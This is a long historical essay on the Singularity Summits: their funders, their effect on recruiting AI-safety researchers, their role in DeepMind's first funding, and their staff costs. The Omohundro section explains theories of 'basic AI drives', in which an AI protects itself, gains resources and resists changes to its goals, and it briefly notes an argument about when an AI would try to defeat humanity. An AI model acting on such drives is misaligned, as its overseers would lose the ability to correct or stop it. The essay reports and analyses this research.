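In 2012 Karnofsky went further and questioned whether Thiel and Kurzweil, whom people had cited to him as impressive supporters of the institute, agreed with its specific views. He had seen no public statement of agreement from either man, and after watching both speak at Summits, he had the impression that they disagreed. Thiel seemed to think that faster innovation in general was good, which fits badly with the belief that advanced AI will be catastrophic by default. Kurzweil seemed to think safety depended on transparency and strong institutions, with no special need for Friendly AI research. Karnofsky thought they might be supporting the institute because of the Summit, or to increase general interest in ambitious technology. He said a clear public endorsement of the institute's arguments from the two men would change his view somewhat.

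Karnofsky seems to have been right about Thiel's opinions, at least. The blog post *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) transcribes part of a talk Thiel gave at the Oxford Union. He recalled that about twenty years earlier, people had thought AI somewhat dangerous and expected to work hard to make it friendly, but were generally optimistic. He remembered the institute as pushing an “accelerationist utopian” idea of technology, in which progress had to go faster, though people should of course be a little careful. When he got back in touch in 2015, it no longer seemed to him to be pushing AI as hard. In his view it had gone from transhumanism, the hope of improving human beings through technology, to a “Luddite” wish to slow things down.

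Thiel may therefore have been funding something different from what the institute thought it was offering. Yudkowsky had given up the race to build AI by about 2003, three years before the first Summit. If Thiel still thought the institute was accelerationist in 2006, his money did not imply agreement about AI risk even then. But he was recalling events from long before, and his later quarrel with Yudkowsky may have affected his memory. The quarrel was bitter by September 2025, when, according to Gizmodo, Thiel said in a lecture that the Antichrist of the 21st century would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, “someone like Greta or Eliezer” (the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky).

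The evidence that Thiel gave because of the Summit is much weaker. He does not mention it in the Oxford passage, and he made his 2006 matching offer before the first Summit. Karnofsky's other suggestion fits better. Thiel's foundation has also funded work on life extension and seasteading (building settlements at sea), and the institute would have suited someone who wanted more ambitious technology of every kind.

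The Summit explains more of Kurzweil's support. His known contributions were mostly his name, his help in founding the conference and his talks there, and he was not one of the three large donors of 2007. Singularity University bought the Summit, so its payment was not a donation. Kurzweil brought the conference much of its fame but did not endorse the institute's reason for running it.

### Karnofsky and Open Philanthropy

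Karnofsky is the most important case because of what happened later. In June 2010 he wrote a post for GiveWell's blog, *Singularity Summit* (2010), after several readers had asked for GiveWell's opinion of the institute. He believed that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and thought it a shame that many people laughed the subject off. He did not think that donating to the institute was a strong opportunity to do good, but he planned to attend that year's Summit to learn more, and he encouraged other interested people to consider attending. By then he had read LessWrong and its predecessor, the blog Overcoming Bias, and had spoken to Michael Vassar, the institute's president, so the Summit did not introduce him to the institute or to AI risk.

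The Summit did offer a next step for people who were curious but unconvinced, which could be useful to a small organisation with unusual views. They could attend without donating or agreeing to anything, and GiveWell could recommend the event to its readers while declining to recommend the charity.

It does not seem to have persuaded Karnofsky at the time. On 27 August 2010, less than two weeks after that year's Summit, he wrote under the post that every idea he had heard for directly reducing threats to humanity's survival seemed to have a negligible expected effect at most. He compared the situation to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger asks for money and makes a claim with no real evidence behind it, but with stakes so enormous that even a tiny chance of its being true seems to oblige you to pay. He thought paying would be a mistake. In the 2011 interview, the institute's staff said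 they agreed and did not rely on that argument. When a reader asked in January 2012 whether his position had changed, Karnofsky replied that he still endorsed everything in the original post.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell and which Karnofsky helped to lead, later became one of MIRI's largest supporters. It made grants in each year from 2016 to 2020, four for general support and one for a programme to retrain people for AI safety work. According to the EA Forum's entry on MIRI, the total had passed $14.7 million by July 2022. That is about fifty times what the institute earned from all its programmes in 2012, its best year for such income while it ran the Summit.

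The grants were so large that if the Summit deserved credit for even one per cent of them, its share would be $147,000, several times what the smaller donors of 2011 are likely to have added. But an influence that small could equally have been negative. In his published criticism, Karnofsky made only one clear use of the Summits, as evidence that Thiel and Kurzweil disagreed with the institute. If the talks affected his opinion of the institute at all up to 2012, they probably lowered it slightly.

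Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI almost four years after the last Summit under the institute. Karnofsky had complained in 2012 that the institute spent most of its time on things other than AI or the theory of Friendly AI. By the time of the grant, MIRI had given up both the conference and its rationality training. Selling the Summit may have helped MIRI win the later grants more than running it did.

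## Whether the Summits brought in researchers

The institute needed money mainly to pay researchers, and it claimed in its 2011 plan that the Summit sometimes brought in researchers too. A speaker might go on to write about AI risk without joining the institute, an audience member might take up the subject as a career, or the institute might hire someone it had met through the conference. It most needed people to hire, but the three people it named in the plan were all speakers: the philosopher David Chalmers, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the economist James Miller.

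### David Chalmers

Chalmers, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness, spoke at the 2009 Summit in New York. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he dates his interest in the subject to the early 1990s, when he was a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University. In 1996 he argued on Australian television that an intelligence explosion was possible, and in 1997, nine years before the first Summit, he came across the word “singularity” on Yudkowsky's website.

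The talk became a paper of nearly sixty pages in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. When Chalmers put it online in May 2010, he called it a written version of his Summit talk, in an announcement that the blog Integral Options (2010) reproduced. The central argument is short:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
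3. If there is, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.
4. So there will be superintelligence.

Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He qualified every step with “absent defeaters”, meaning that a nuclear war or a decision not to build such machines could stop the process. He mainly supported the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to copy its workings in a computer, and that the copy would be as intelligent as the original. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

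The talk also dealt with safety. Chalmers discussed developing AI inside a simulated world from which nothing could escape, and Wood, who was in the audience, took the title of his report, *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation* (2009), from that discussion. Wood named Chalmers the star speaker of the day and thought most of the others had covered material he already knew. Kurzweil was apparently less impressed. According to live coverage by The New Atlantis (2009), he disputed much of what Chalmers had said about how to pursue the Singularity and thought some of his questions weren't really important.

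Philosophers were more critical. That autumn, a blogger at Rationally Speaking (2009) heard Chalmers present the argument and complained that he had refused to define any of his three levels of AI, a serious fault in a philosophy talk. The published paper defines them, so Chalmers seems to have benefited from the academic audiences he spoke to after the Summit. He thanked several of those audiences, along with the people he had met in New York.

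Chalmers is the best case for the Summit because he credits it himself. In a footnote to *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) says he was “spurred to think further about these issues by an invitation to speak” at the Summit. He had been interested in them for more than fifteen years without writing such a paper, and he finished one within eight months of the talk. He might have written it eventually, but the invitation at least brought the work forward.

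Chalmers's *The singularity* brought the subject to academics who had mostly ignored it. The journal published 26 commentaries on the paper, and the contributors included nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers. By Chalmers's count, about fifteen of the articles endorsed the singularity or leaned that way, and about seven rejected it outright. Carl Shulman, a researcher at the institute, wrote one of the commentaries with Nick Bostrom, so the symposium also gave the institute's own staff an academic audience. The Australian National University lists 427 citations for the paper.

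However, most of this discussion was about whether superintelligence would arrive, or about consciousness and personal identity. Chalmers counted only three commentaries that focused on how to make the outcome good. In its strategy for the following year, MIRI (2013) classed his paper as expository research, which clarifies existing ideas so that others can build on them. MIRI had found such work highly useful but doubted that more of it would help much. The Summit helped produce an influential introduction to the institute's subject, but Chalmers did not become a Friendly AI researcher.

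### Steve Omohundro

Omohundro's work was closer to the institute's central concern, but he had done much of it before he spoke at a Summit. In *Steve Omohundro and the future of superintelligence*, Omohundro (2011) recalled that he had worked in AI for decades, starting with research on machine vision as a student. *Steve Omohundro* (2007), a Kurzweil Library news item from a few days before that year's Summit, describes him as president of Self-Aware Systems, a company developing programs able to understand and improve themselves.

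In his Summit talk, Omohundro argued that a program that had rewritten itself many times would become predictable. His reasoning, in Omohundro (2007), *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, begins with wasted resources. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without ever reaching a place he prefers to stay. A program able to inspect itself would find such flaws and have a reason to remove them. Omohundro cited a theorem that an agent with no flaws of this general kind must act like the rational agent of economics, choosing whatever it expects to satisfy its preferences best.

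Such an agent can pursue almost any goal better with more resources, and usually cannot pursue it at all once it is switched off. So a program built only to play chess would try to protect itself, use its resources efficiently, acquire more of them and find new ways to reach its goal. Omohundro called these tendencies drives. A designer could counteract them by adding goals that conflict with them, but the program would always be under some pressure to follow them. The institute also argued that a machine need not hate people to endanger them, and Omohundro derived this point in front of a Summit audience.

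But Omohundro told that audience that he had already written a paper with the full argument and a mathematical appendix. This was presumably *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007), which he posted four weeks later and which has the same four drives. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the better-known version, followed at the end of November. In it he tried to make the case as directly as possible. Its abstract does not list creativity as a drive and gives more prominence to an AI's efforts to stop anyone from changing its goals, which had been part of self-preservation in the talk.

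Questions at the Summit may have prompted some of these changes. In March 2008, Omohundro credited comments, particularly those of Shulman, who was connected with the institute, for additions to the paper (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). It is not clear that he and Shulman met through the Summit. He also presented his work elsewhere. He lectured on self-improving AI at Stanford just over six weeks after the Summit (Omohundro 2007, *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*), and "The Basic AI Drives" appeared the following February in the proceedings of a new conference on artificial general intelligence.

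The institute made use of Omohundro's work. Shulman (2010) argued in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that the drives were less threatening when an AI could not be confident of defeating humanity, since a lower chance of success would make cooperation more attractive to it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares later tried to turn the mainly philosophical argument into mathematics in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. The Summit gave Omohundro an audience and perhaps useful criticism, but he would very probably have published his account of the drives without it. The institute implied in its plan that the conference had a larger role than these dates support.

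### James Miller and later speakers

Miller, an economist at Smith College, spoke at the 2008 Summit. His known contribution to the subject is *Singularity Rising*, a popular book on the prospect of smarter-than-human intelligence and how to prepare for it. According to the economist Robin Hanson's review on Overcoming Bias, *Miller's Singularity Rising*, Miller was confident that superintelligence would come by some path but did not say which path was likely or when it would arrive.

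Miller's book came out in October 2012, four years after the talk and more than a year after the plan that praised his work. The institute may have seen a draft, but it can't have been judging the book's effect. Simon & Schuster's author page, *James D. Miller*, mentions the Summit talk and then the institute's description of his work as "important". The institute cited Miller as a credit to its conference and his publisher used the institute's praise to promote him, but neither is evidence that the talk led to the book.

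Miller was also connected with the institute through the blog Overcoming Bias, where he and Shulman wrote guest posts for Hanson and Yudkowsky's long debate about the intelligence explosion in late 2008. In *Editor's Blog Review*, published in H+ Magazine, Rothman thought that readers who knew the field would recognise the views in Miller's book from the institute's publications and LessWrong. Miller may well have met people at the Summit who encouraged him to write the book, but the blogs are a better explanation for its content.

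The link is weaker still for speakers who became prominent in AI safety later. The physicist Max Tegmark later helped found the Future of Life Institute, which works on threats from powerful technology, and Chris Olah became known for research on how neural networks work internally. Both spoke at a Summit, but neither is known to have credited it with leading him into the field. The institute chose interesting speakers, and some would have done notable work anyway. The 2010 Summit's connection with Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, is better documented, but it concerned funding for building AI.

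### How the institute's researchers arrived

The institute's researchers left better records of how they arrived, and the Summit hardly appears in them. Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in late 2011, gave the fullest account in his *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*. He was living in Los Angeles and assumed he wasn't special enough to apply even as an unpaid visiting fellow, until Louie Helm, a volunteer at the institute, called him on Skype and talked him into it. Within nine months Muehlhauser had gone from intern to researcher to director. He had already written on LessWrong about how the institute could publish in mainstream journals.

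Shulman also volunteered for the institute for a long time before it hired him as a staff researcher at the end of summer 2011. He was commenting on Omohundro's paper by early 2008 and wrote several papers of his own. It is unclear how he or Anna Salamon, who was recruiting others by December 2009, first came across the institute.

Three mathematically minded recruits emerged just as the Summits ended. In its December 2012 newsletter, the Singularity Institute named Benja Fallenstein, a mathematics student in Vienna, a research associate and cited Fallenstein's LessWrong posts on logical uncertainty as an example of the original research done on the site. Paul Christiano took part in a small workshop on Friendly AI mathematics in November 2012. Nate Soares, who later ran MIRI, came to it through a list of recommended courses for mathematical researchers that MIRI posted online in March 2013.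 MIRI's *2013 in Review* reports that Soares studied several of the textbooks and was then able to attend a workshop that year.

The institute held two research workshops in the months after Summits, but neither seems to have grown out of the conference. The November 2012 workshop opened four weeks after the last Summit under the institute, and both took place in the San Francisco area. However, two of the workshop's four participants, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, had been working together for years, and a visitor to the Summit is unlikely to have stayed a month for the workshop. A larger workshop, on decision theory, took place in March 2010, five months after the New York Summit. Muehlhauser traced that work to Yudkowsky's blog posts about open problems, which readers had answered with solutions. The workshop led to a mailing list on which people outside the staff, such as Wei Dai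 and Stuart Armstrong, continued to make progress.

These records are probably somewhat biased toward LessWrong. Muehlhauser told his story to the site's readers to persuade others to apply, and a reader who joined because of a Summit had less reason to write about it there. Shulman or Christiano could also have attended a Summit early on and been impressed. But if the Summits had been an important source of researchers, at least one of the six would probably have mentioned them.

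### The Visiting Fellows and LessWrong

The Visiting Fellows programme brought people to live and work with the institute's staff. In the summer of 2009, a few months after LessWrong began, 15 of its readers stayed in a large house in Santa Clara. Later that year, Salamon posted the SIAI call for fellows on the site, announcing a longer-running version. The institute paid for room, board and, where necessary, airfare, but gave no other stipend. The projects included decision theory, academic papers on AI risk, and a website where visitors could combine their own probability estimates about the future. Nineteen people had emailed by the time she replied to one of the first commenters.

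Two former participants described the results under her post. A Swedish software developer had spent five weeks of his holiday there and worked on papers with Shulman. He then returned and looked for a job in the Bay Area, partly to make it easier to donate and take part. The other had gone back as a volunteer and was mostly writing, including academic papers. The programme also took in Muehlhauser. These are small numbers, but the staff could watch each person work on the institute's problems for weeks and judge whether to keep working with them, which they could not do with a conference audience.

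The institute's staff reported in early 2011 that the programme cost $15,000 a month. At that rate, a year of it probably cost more than the entire 2010 Summit. The programme also had no ticket revenue, so the Summit was much easier to sustain financially.

In two cases, the institute instead found capable people through its writing and then used some of their time on the Summit. The Swedish developer spent part of his stay working on the conference website. In late 2012 the institute thanked Ethan Dickinson, a volunteer who was transcribing the videos of that year's talks and had first become interested in rationality through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction. According to Muehlhauser, the story had brought several valuable people into the community and accounted for perhaps a fifth or a quarter of the money raised in the 2011 summer appeal.

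LessWrong shouldn't get too much credit for bringing in researchers either. At the end of 2013, after seven Summits, almost five years of LessWrong and a fellowship programme, MIRI had five full-time staff, and Yudkowsky was the only researcher among them. It had many more part-time collaborators and research associates, and most of those it described in detail had come through its writing or through personal contact.

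### The research workshops of 2013

MIRI's 2013 workshops show, for comparison, what a programme designed to find researchers could do. MIRI held five, starting with a three-week workshop in April followed by four that lasted a week each. Attendance ranged from 8 to 13, and 35 different researchers took part in all. Each workshop opened with a day or two of tutorials on open problems, which the participants then tried to solve.

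From June, people could also apply through MIRI's website. By the end of the year, MIRI had received 227 serious applications and considered 180. It judged 60 of those applicants promising, and 23 of the 60 attended a workshop that year. MIRI had previously had little or no contact with about half of the 23. It expected to hire two of the year's workshop participants in the first half of 2014, though one was still waiting for a visa.

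The workshops cost little. In its strategy for the year, MIRI planned to spend only about $5,000 on each workshop after the April one, so the four later workshops should have cost about $20,000. The real figure was probably higher, because the plan assumed four to eight participants and three of the four workshops had more than eight. The estimate also leaves out the April workshop and staff pay. But even three times that amount, $60,000, would have been well below the first Summit's direct cost of about $110,000, and MIRI expected to get two full-time researchers from the workshops.

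The costs of the two programmes are not quite comparable, since ticket buyers and sponsors paid for most or all of the later Summits, while MIRI had to find the workshop money itself. A better comparison is how directly each reached possible researchers. A Summit drew an audience of 800 or more, most of whom could never have done the research. The workshops brought in a few dozen people whom MIRI had chosen, nearly half of them with doctorates, mostly in mathematics or computer science. Almost all were under 30 and had few publications, and MIRI wanted more experienced recruits, but it could see at first hand which participants made progress.

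The workshops also had advantages over the early Summits. By 2013 MIRI had written up several problems precisely enough for a mathematician to start work on them. A talented student who left the 2007 Summit eager to help would have found little of this kind. Even in late 2011, when a LessWrong user asked what a brilliant mathematician could do for the institute, Muehlhauser said that the staff had not yet found time to write up the technical problems properly, and he referred people to Yudkowsky's talk at that year's Summit in the meantime. The recording of that talk probably did more to attract the right people than the rest of the programme.

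MIRI also believed that the conferences had helped bring people to its workshops. In December 2012 the institute said that its movement-building through the Summit, LessWrong and other programmes had created “a pool of potential researchers”, and that qualified people were now available if it could afford them. This is plausible, since about half of the 23 promising applicants who attended already had some contact with MIRI, and an applicant unknown to its staff may still have watched a Summit talk online. Supporters who had learned of the institute at a Summit could also have passed the application page to friends.

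However, the institute credited the Summit and LessWrong together, and the people whose route into the pool is known usually came through LessWrong. A generous guess is that a quarter of the dozen or so applicants with earlier contact got it through a Summit, which would be about three people in seven years. The application form brought in about as many complete newcomers in seven months as the pool had supplied altogether.

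## How the 2010 Summit helped DeepMind get funded

The Summits' best-documented effect on AI itself was an unplanned one: they helped DeepMind get funded. Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, spoke at the 2010 Summit in San Francisco and met Thiel through it. Thiel then became the first major investor in DeepMind, the London company Hassabis was setting up to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Google bought DeepMind in January 2014.

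### The minute with Thiel

Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation to the Summit. By this account, his lecture there was an “alibi”, and he really needed one minute with Thiel, who funded the conference. This would be weak evidence of Hassabis's motives on its own, because he refused to be interviewed for the article and most of Hodson's 25 sources spoke anonymously. But Hassabis has since told *The New York Times* much the same: “I was preparing for that meeting for a year,” as quoted in Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023).

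His talk was still serious. It was titled "A systems neuroscience approach to building AGI", and *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, the web page for a podcast interview with him, lists it as further reading. Hassabis rejected the two usual approaches to building AGI. He thought the mind was too subtle for anyone to write down all the rules of thought as a program, and that copying the brain's physical networks was like trying to understand Microsoft Excel by examining a computer's transistors. He proposed instead to imitate the brain's general methods, such as replaying experiences during sleep to learn from them. DeepMind's name appeared in public for the first time in a corner of his opening slide.

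Hassabis talked to Thiel at a party at Thiel's house. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so he brought up the bishop and the knight, which have the same value but very different strengths. Thiel agreed to meet him and his co-founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the next day. Hassabis later recalled that Thiel decided to invest during that meeting. The *Times* put the investment at about $2.25 million.

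Yudkowsky's part is less certain, because the best account of it is second-hand. According to Millicosm's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, Legg brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced the pair to Thiel. This is compatible with the chess story, since Yudkowsky could have made the introduction before Hassabis used his minute with Thiel. As a Summit speaker, Hassabis could probably have introduced himself at Thiel's party, but an introduction from Yudkowsky may have helped because other guests were pitching ideas too and Thiel already supported the institute.

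The institute contributed the conference and the place on its programme. Some later accounts say that Thiel hosted the Summit and leave out the institute. It is unclear whether anyone at the institute, even Yudkowsky, asked if it was wise to help an AGI company find money. Legg's presence may have reassured Yudkowsky, since Legg had written about the dangers of superintelligent machines in his 2008 doctoral thesis. In its 2011 plan, the institute praised the work of some Summit speakers, but not Hassabis's.

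### The money

The reported sums roughly agree. Hodson says that DeepMind raised £2 million, of which Thiel contributed £1.4 million. At late-2010 exchange rates of roughly $1.60 to the pound, Thiel's share was about $2.24 million, which almost exactly matches the *Times* figure. Mallaby was probably rounding when he told the podcaster Ferriss (2026) that Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, invested $2 million at a valuation of $4 million and so got half the company.

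Mallaby differs from the other accounts mainly on who deserves the credit. In his telling, Thiel was interested but kept his distance, while Luke Nosek, a Founders Fund partner who had worked with Thiel at PayPal, was enthusiastic. Nosek was looking for another founder like Elon Musk. The other partners were reluctant to invest in a London company, and Nosek got the deal through by promising to fly there for board meetings. If so, the party got DeepMind a hearing but did not secure the investment, despite Hassabis's recollection of the first meeting.

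Thiel's reasons for investing in DeepMind had little to do with safety. Hodson reports that Thiel told the 2009 Summit his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive, not that robots would rise up. He thought the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. So anyone at the institute who had listened to that talk knew that its main donor wanted AI sooner. His stake in DeepMind was about nine times his gift to the institute at around the same time, although the stake was an investment and made him a large profit.

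Tallinn was not one of DeepMind's original backers, though people sometimes name him as one alongside Thiel. He corrected this in a comment on LessWrong. He took no part in the first round, and his investment fund joined only the second and third, ending up with about 1% of the company. DeepMind already had researchers and a board by then, so the Summit deserves little credit for his investment.

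Founders Fund became less willing to invest as the sums grew. Mallaby says it promised to lead the third round but backed out at the last minute, though it still put in some money. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's book, gives Thiel's reasons as the expense and his sense, odd for 2012, that AI had become too mainstream. The resulting shortage of money helped push Hassabis towards Google. The investor he had found through the Summit provided enough money to start DeepMind but not enough to keep it independent.

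### Altman's remark

On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI, and had helped DeepMind get funded when AGI was far outside respectable opinion. Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) reproduces the post and treats it as an attack in a dispute, since Yudkowsky had been warning that companies such as Altman's would get everyone killed.

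Altman was not involved in DeepMind's first round, so his remark adds little evidence about what happened in 2010, but it shows that the head of a rival company thought the introduction important enough to mention thirteen years later. Yudkowsky does not seem to have replied. Some people on LessWrong credit him with a similar admission, but they seem to be going from memory.

### Whether the Summit harmed the mission

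The case that the Summit did harm here depends on three premises:

1. Without the Summit, DeepMind would have found its first money later, or not at all.
2. DeepMind's success brought advanced AI closer.
3. The people at DeepMind who worried about safety did not make AI safer by enough to compensate.

Without the Summit, DeepMind would probably have been funded later, though the delay may have been short. In 2010 AI could not reliably recognise a photograph of a cat, and according to Mallaby most people thought Hassabis's idea was nuts. Hassabis recalled that Thiel had never invested outside the United States. Hassabis spent a year arranging one minute with Thiel, so he presumably knew of no easier way to reach him.

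But a founder that determined would not have given up. Legg already knew the people around Yudkowsky, who could have introduced Hassabis to Thiel by email. Nosek was looking for exactly this sort of company. The sum was small for a rich technology investor, and Tallinn, who became interested in the subject at about the same time, could have afforded it. DeepMind would probably have found a first investor within a year or two.

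Even a delay of that length could have mattered a lot. In 2012 AlexNet, an image-recognition program from Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory in Toronto, beat its rivals so clearly that large companies began competing for AI researchers. By then DeepMind had been hiring for two years, often in Europe, where Google and Facebook were not yet looking. If DeepMind had started in 2012, it would have had to compete with Google for the same people with $2 million. Hodson suggests that moving early to hire and keep the best people may have been DeepMind's greatest accomplishment.

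DeepMind certainly advanced the field, which supports the second premise. At the end of 2013 it showed a program that learned to play Atari video games by trial and error. In 2016 its AlphaGo beat one of the best players of the board game Go, a decade earlier than experts expected. Mallaby estimates that Google spent close to $10 billion on DeepMind's research in the ten years after buying it. Some of that money would have gone into AI anyway, but Google might not have spent so much on general intelligence without a team that already had results.

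The language models behind today's chatbots owe less to DeepMind. AlexNet had no connection with the Summit, and researchers elsewhere at Google invented the transformer, the design these models use. Around 2019 DeepMind underestimated how much making models larger would improve them, and it fell behind OpenAI. It does not lead now either. In *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, Albergotti (2026) put Google's models roughly six months behind the frontier on coding. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 to become chairman (Engadget, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*, 2026).

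DeepMind's larger effect on the pace of AI may have come through its rivals. Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, boasted about it to Google co-founder Larry Page, which may have prompted Google to buy it. Musk tried to buy the company himself but lost. In 2015 he helped found OpenAI, partly to keep Google from controlling AI, and in 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT. Mallaby concludes that once consumers embraced ChatGPT, the reasons for AI companies to move gradually “crumbled”.

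If that chain holds, the 2010 party helped to start both DeepMind and the race between AI companies. But each link reduces the Summit's share of the responsibility. Musk had also quarrelled with Page over whether it would matter if machines replaced humanity, and this could have led him to start a competitor even if Google had never bought DeepMind. Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. *Book review* disputes this because Musk and Altman seem to have started the race for personal reasons. If personal motives did matter that much, it is more plausible that different early introductions would have led to a slower or less hostile race.

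The third premise is the hardest to judge, because DeepMind's founders did take the danger seriously. Legg told LessWrong readers in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century, and he later led the company's work on AGI safety. Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd", in Mallaby's words, but he thought AI would be safest if the best developers worked on it together, as physicists had in the Manhattan Project. A company run by such people was surely a better place for AGI research than a hedge fund. The Summit deserves little credit for their views, since Legg held his before 2010, but it may have given people with those views a head start.

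The founders also tried to make safety a condition of the sale to Google. Hodson describes a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, that gave an Ethics Board control of any AGI DeepMind might build. A source told him the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of its most dangerous technology. The aim was right from the institute's point of view, because a company under commercial pressure would have had to answer to people whose job was to consider the danger.

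In practice the board achieved little. Its members' names remained secret. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans at a meeting at the offices of Musk's company SpaceX and then backed OpenAI, which Hassabis regarded as a double-cross. The meeting may therefore have done more to advance the AI race than to improve safety. Millicosm calls the plan a complete failure and says that no oversight committee exists today, and that Google has completely absorbed DeepMind and sells military technology to the government.

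It is also doubtful that much of this effort came from people connected with the institute. *Book review* names Suleyman as the DeepMind leader most eager for an ethics and safety board, and his background was in charity work and public policy. Legg's influence is harder to see from outside, because he worked on research. Tallinn's 1% stake gave him no power to direct the company, though he may have persuaded people in conversation.

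DeepMind's caution would have mattered most if the company had stayed far enough ahead of everyone else to slow down. Hassabis hoped for roughly this, but OpenAI's founding ended that hope. Since then DeepMind has had to keep up with competitors whatever its founders believe about the risks. Its safety research has presumably done some good, but it's difficult to argue that this outweighs the competition that DeepMind's success provoked.

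The institute was also doing little safety research to offset faster AI progress. At the end of 2013 MIRI still had only one full-time researcher, while DeepMind had about fifty, so any time the Summit took away from safety research was a real loss. The loss may have been only a few months, because much of the later progress came from elsewhere, but nothing else the Summits did is likely to have affected the development of AI as much.

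## Staff time, research forgone and the sale of the Summit

The 2010 Summit's surplus was so small that whether the event made or lost money depends on whether one counts the organisers' wages. The staff time matters too, because the institute had four full-time employees in early 2011 and seven at the end of that year. A month that one of them spent on the conference was a noticeable share of the institute's work.

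### Who organised the Summits

Emerson directed the institute during the first three Summits, but nobody has published an account of how he divided his time. In MIRI's review of 2013, Muehlhauser wrote that the organisation consisted of Yudkowsky alone until 2004, and that by 2006 most of its effort was going into outreach, as it did until early 2013. So the Summits coincided almost exactly with the years in which the institute gave research the least attention. The conference was only part of the reason, since Muehlhauser also counted the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, as outreach.

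After Emerson left in early 2009, the work probably fell mainly to Vassar, the president, and Amy Willey, whom the Singularity Institute hired that December. In its December 2012 letter to supporters, the institute thanked these two above everyone else and called Willey the "Summit organizer". She was also the chief operating officer. Volunteers helped with tasks such as the website and the transcripts.

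The researchers seem to have had little to do with the Summit for most of the year. In February 2011, eight months before the next conference, Karnofsky asked the institute's staff to describe everything they were doing. They described the work of seven people, none of whom was working on the Summit, and mentioned it only when discussing finances. Willey was not among the seven, so the Summit may have been her job alone at that stage.

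The Summit took up more staff time close to the event. After the 2010 Summit, a donor who had attended told critics on LessWrong that everybody at the institute had been busy with the conference and an academic workshop that followed it. In December 2011 a LessWrong reader asked why the institute had so little research progress to show. Muehlhauser agreed that it needed to publish more, and said he had been trying to "squeeze in hours" for writing papers around helping with the Summit and, more recently, running the institute. He had become a research fellow only that September, and the Summit was in mid-October, so the conference must have taken up a good part of his first weeks in the job.

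This is the clearest evidence that a Summit delayed research, but the delay was probably short. Most of the papers Muehlhauser had in mind summarized existing ideas. He thought only one, on open problems in Friendly AI, could count as significant research progress. That paper mattered because the institute still had no precise list of problems to offer mathematicians.

Better evidence is unlikely to turn up. In its August 2011 plan, the Singularity Institute proposed that employees keep work logs that the board and executives could read. If this was still only a proposal, nobody had recorded the hours staff spent on the first five Summits.

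### A rough estimate of the staff cost

The four salaries that the institute's staff reported to Karnofsky allow a rough estimate of the cost of staff time for a Summit held around then. The shares of time in the table are assumptions.

| Employee | Salary | Assumed share of the year | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy Willey | $50,000 | 50% | $25,000 |
| Michael Vassar | $60,000 | 25% | $15,000 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | $80,000 | 5% | $4,000 |
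| Anna Salamon | $36,000 | 5% | $1,800 |
| Total | $226,000 | 20% | $45,800 |

Half a year on the Summit seems reasonable for an organiser who also ran the office. A president would normally approach speakers and sponsors, which could take a quarter of his time. Five per cent of a researcher's year is about two and a half weeks, enough to prepare a talk, attend the event and help beforehand. The estimate leaves out payroll taxes, the visiting fellows and all volunteer work.

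If the 2010 Summit earned about $14,000 more than its direct costs, it lost about $32,000 on these assumptions once staff time is counted. Halving every share of staff time lowers the staff cost to $22,900, which is still more than the surplus. The Summit would have covered its staff cost only if these four people had spent no more than about 6% of their paid time on it, or roughly three weeks each. That is hard to believe for a two-day conference with about 25 speakers, so the 2010 Summit probably lost money. The 2011 Summit may have earned enough to cover a similar staff cost, but its accounts are too unclear to tell.

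The institute could have used the $45,800 to employ another researcher at Salamon's salary for more than a year. Two of its research staff, Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk, worked for room, board and $1,500 a month, and the money would have covered both their stipends for fifteen months. But the institute could not simply have turned its organisers into researchers. Only Yudkowsky's and Salamon's shares in the table are researchers' time, and they total about five weeks a year. At that rate, the seven Summits would have taken about eight months of one researcher's work.

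Not everything the organisers would otherwise have done was close to the mission. In early 2011 Vassar was working on what he called the Persistent Problems Group, a panel of recognised experts who would make sense of the research on popular but confusing subjects such as diet. The staff hoped that the panel would be useful in itself and would show that the institute's people were good at judging evidence. Without the Summit, Vassar might well have spent some of his time organising reviews of nutrition research.

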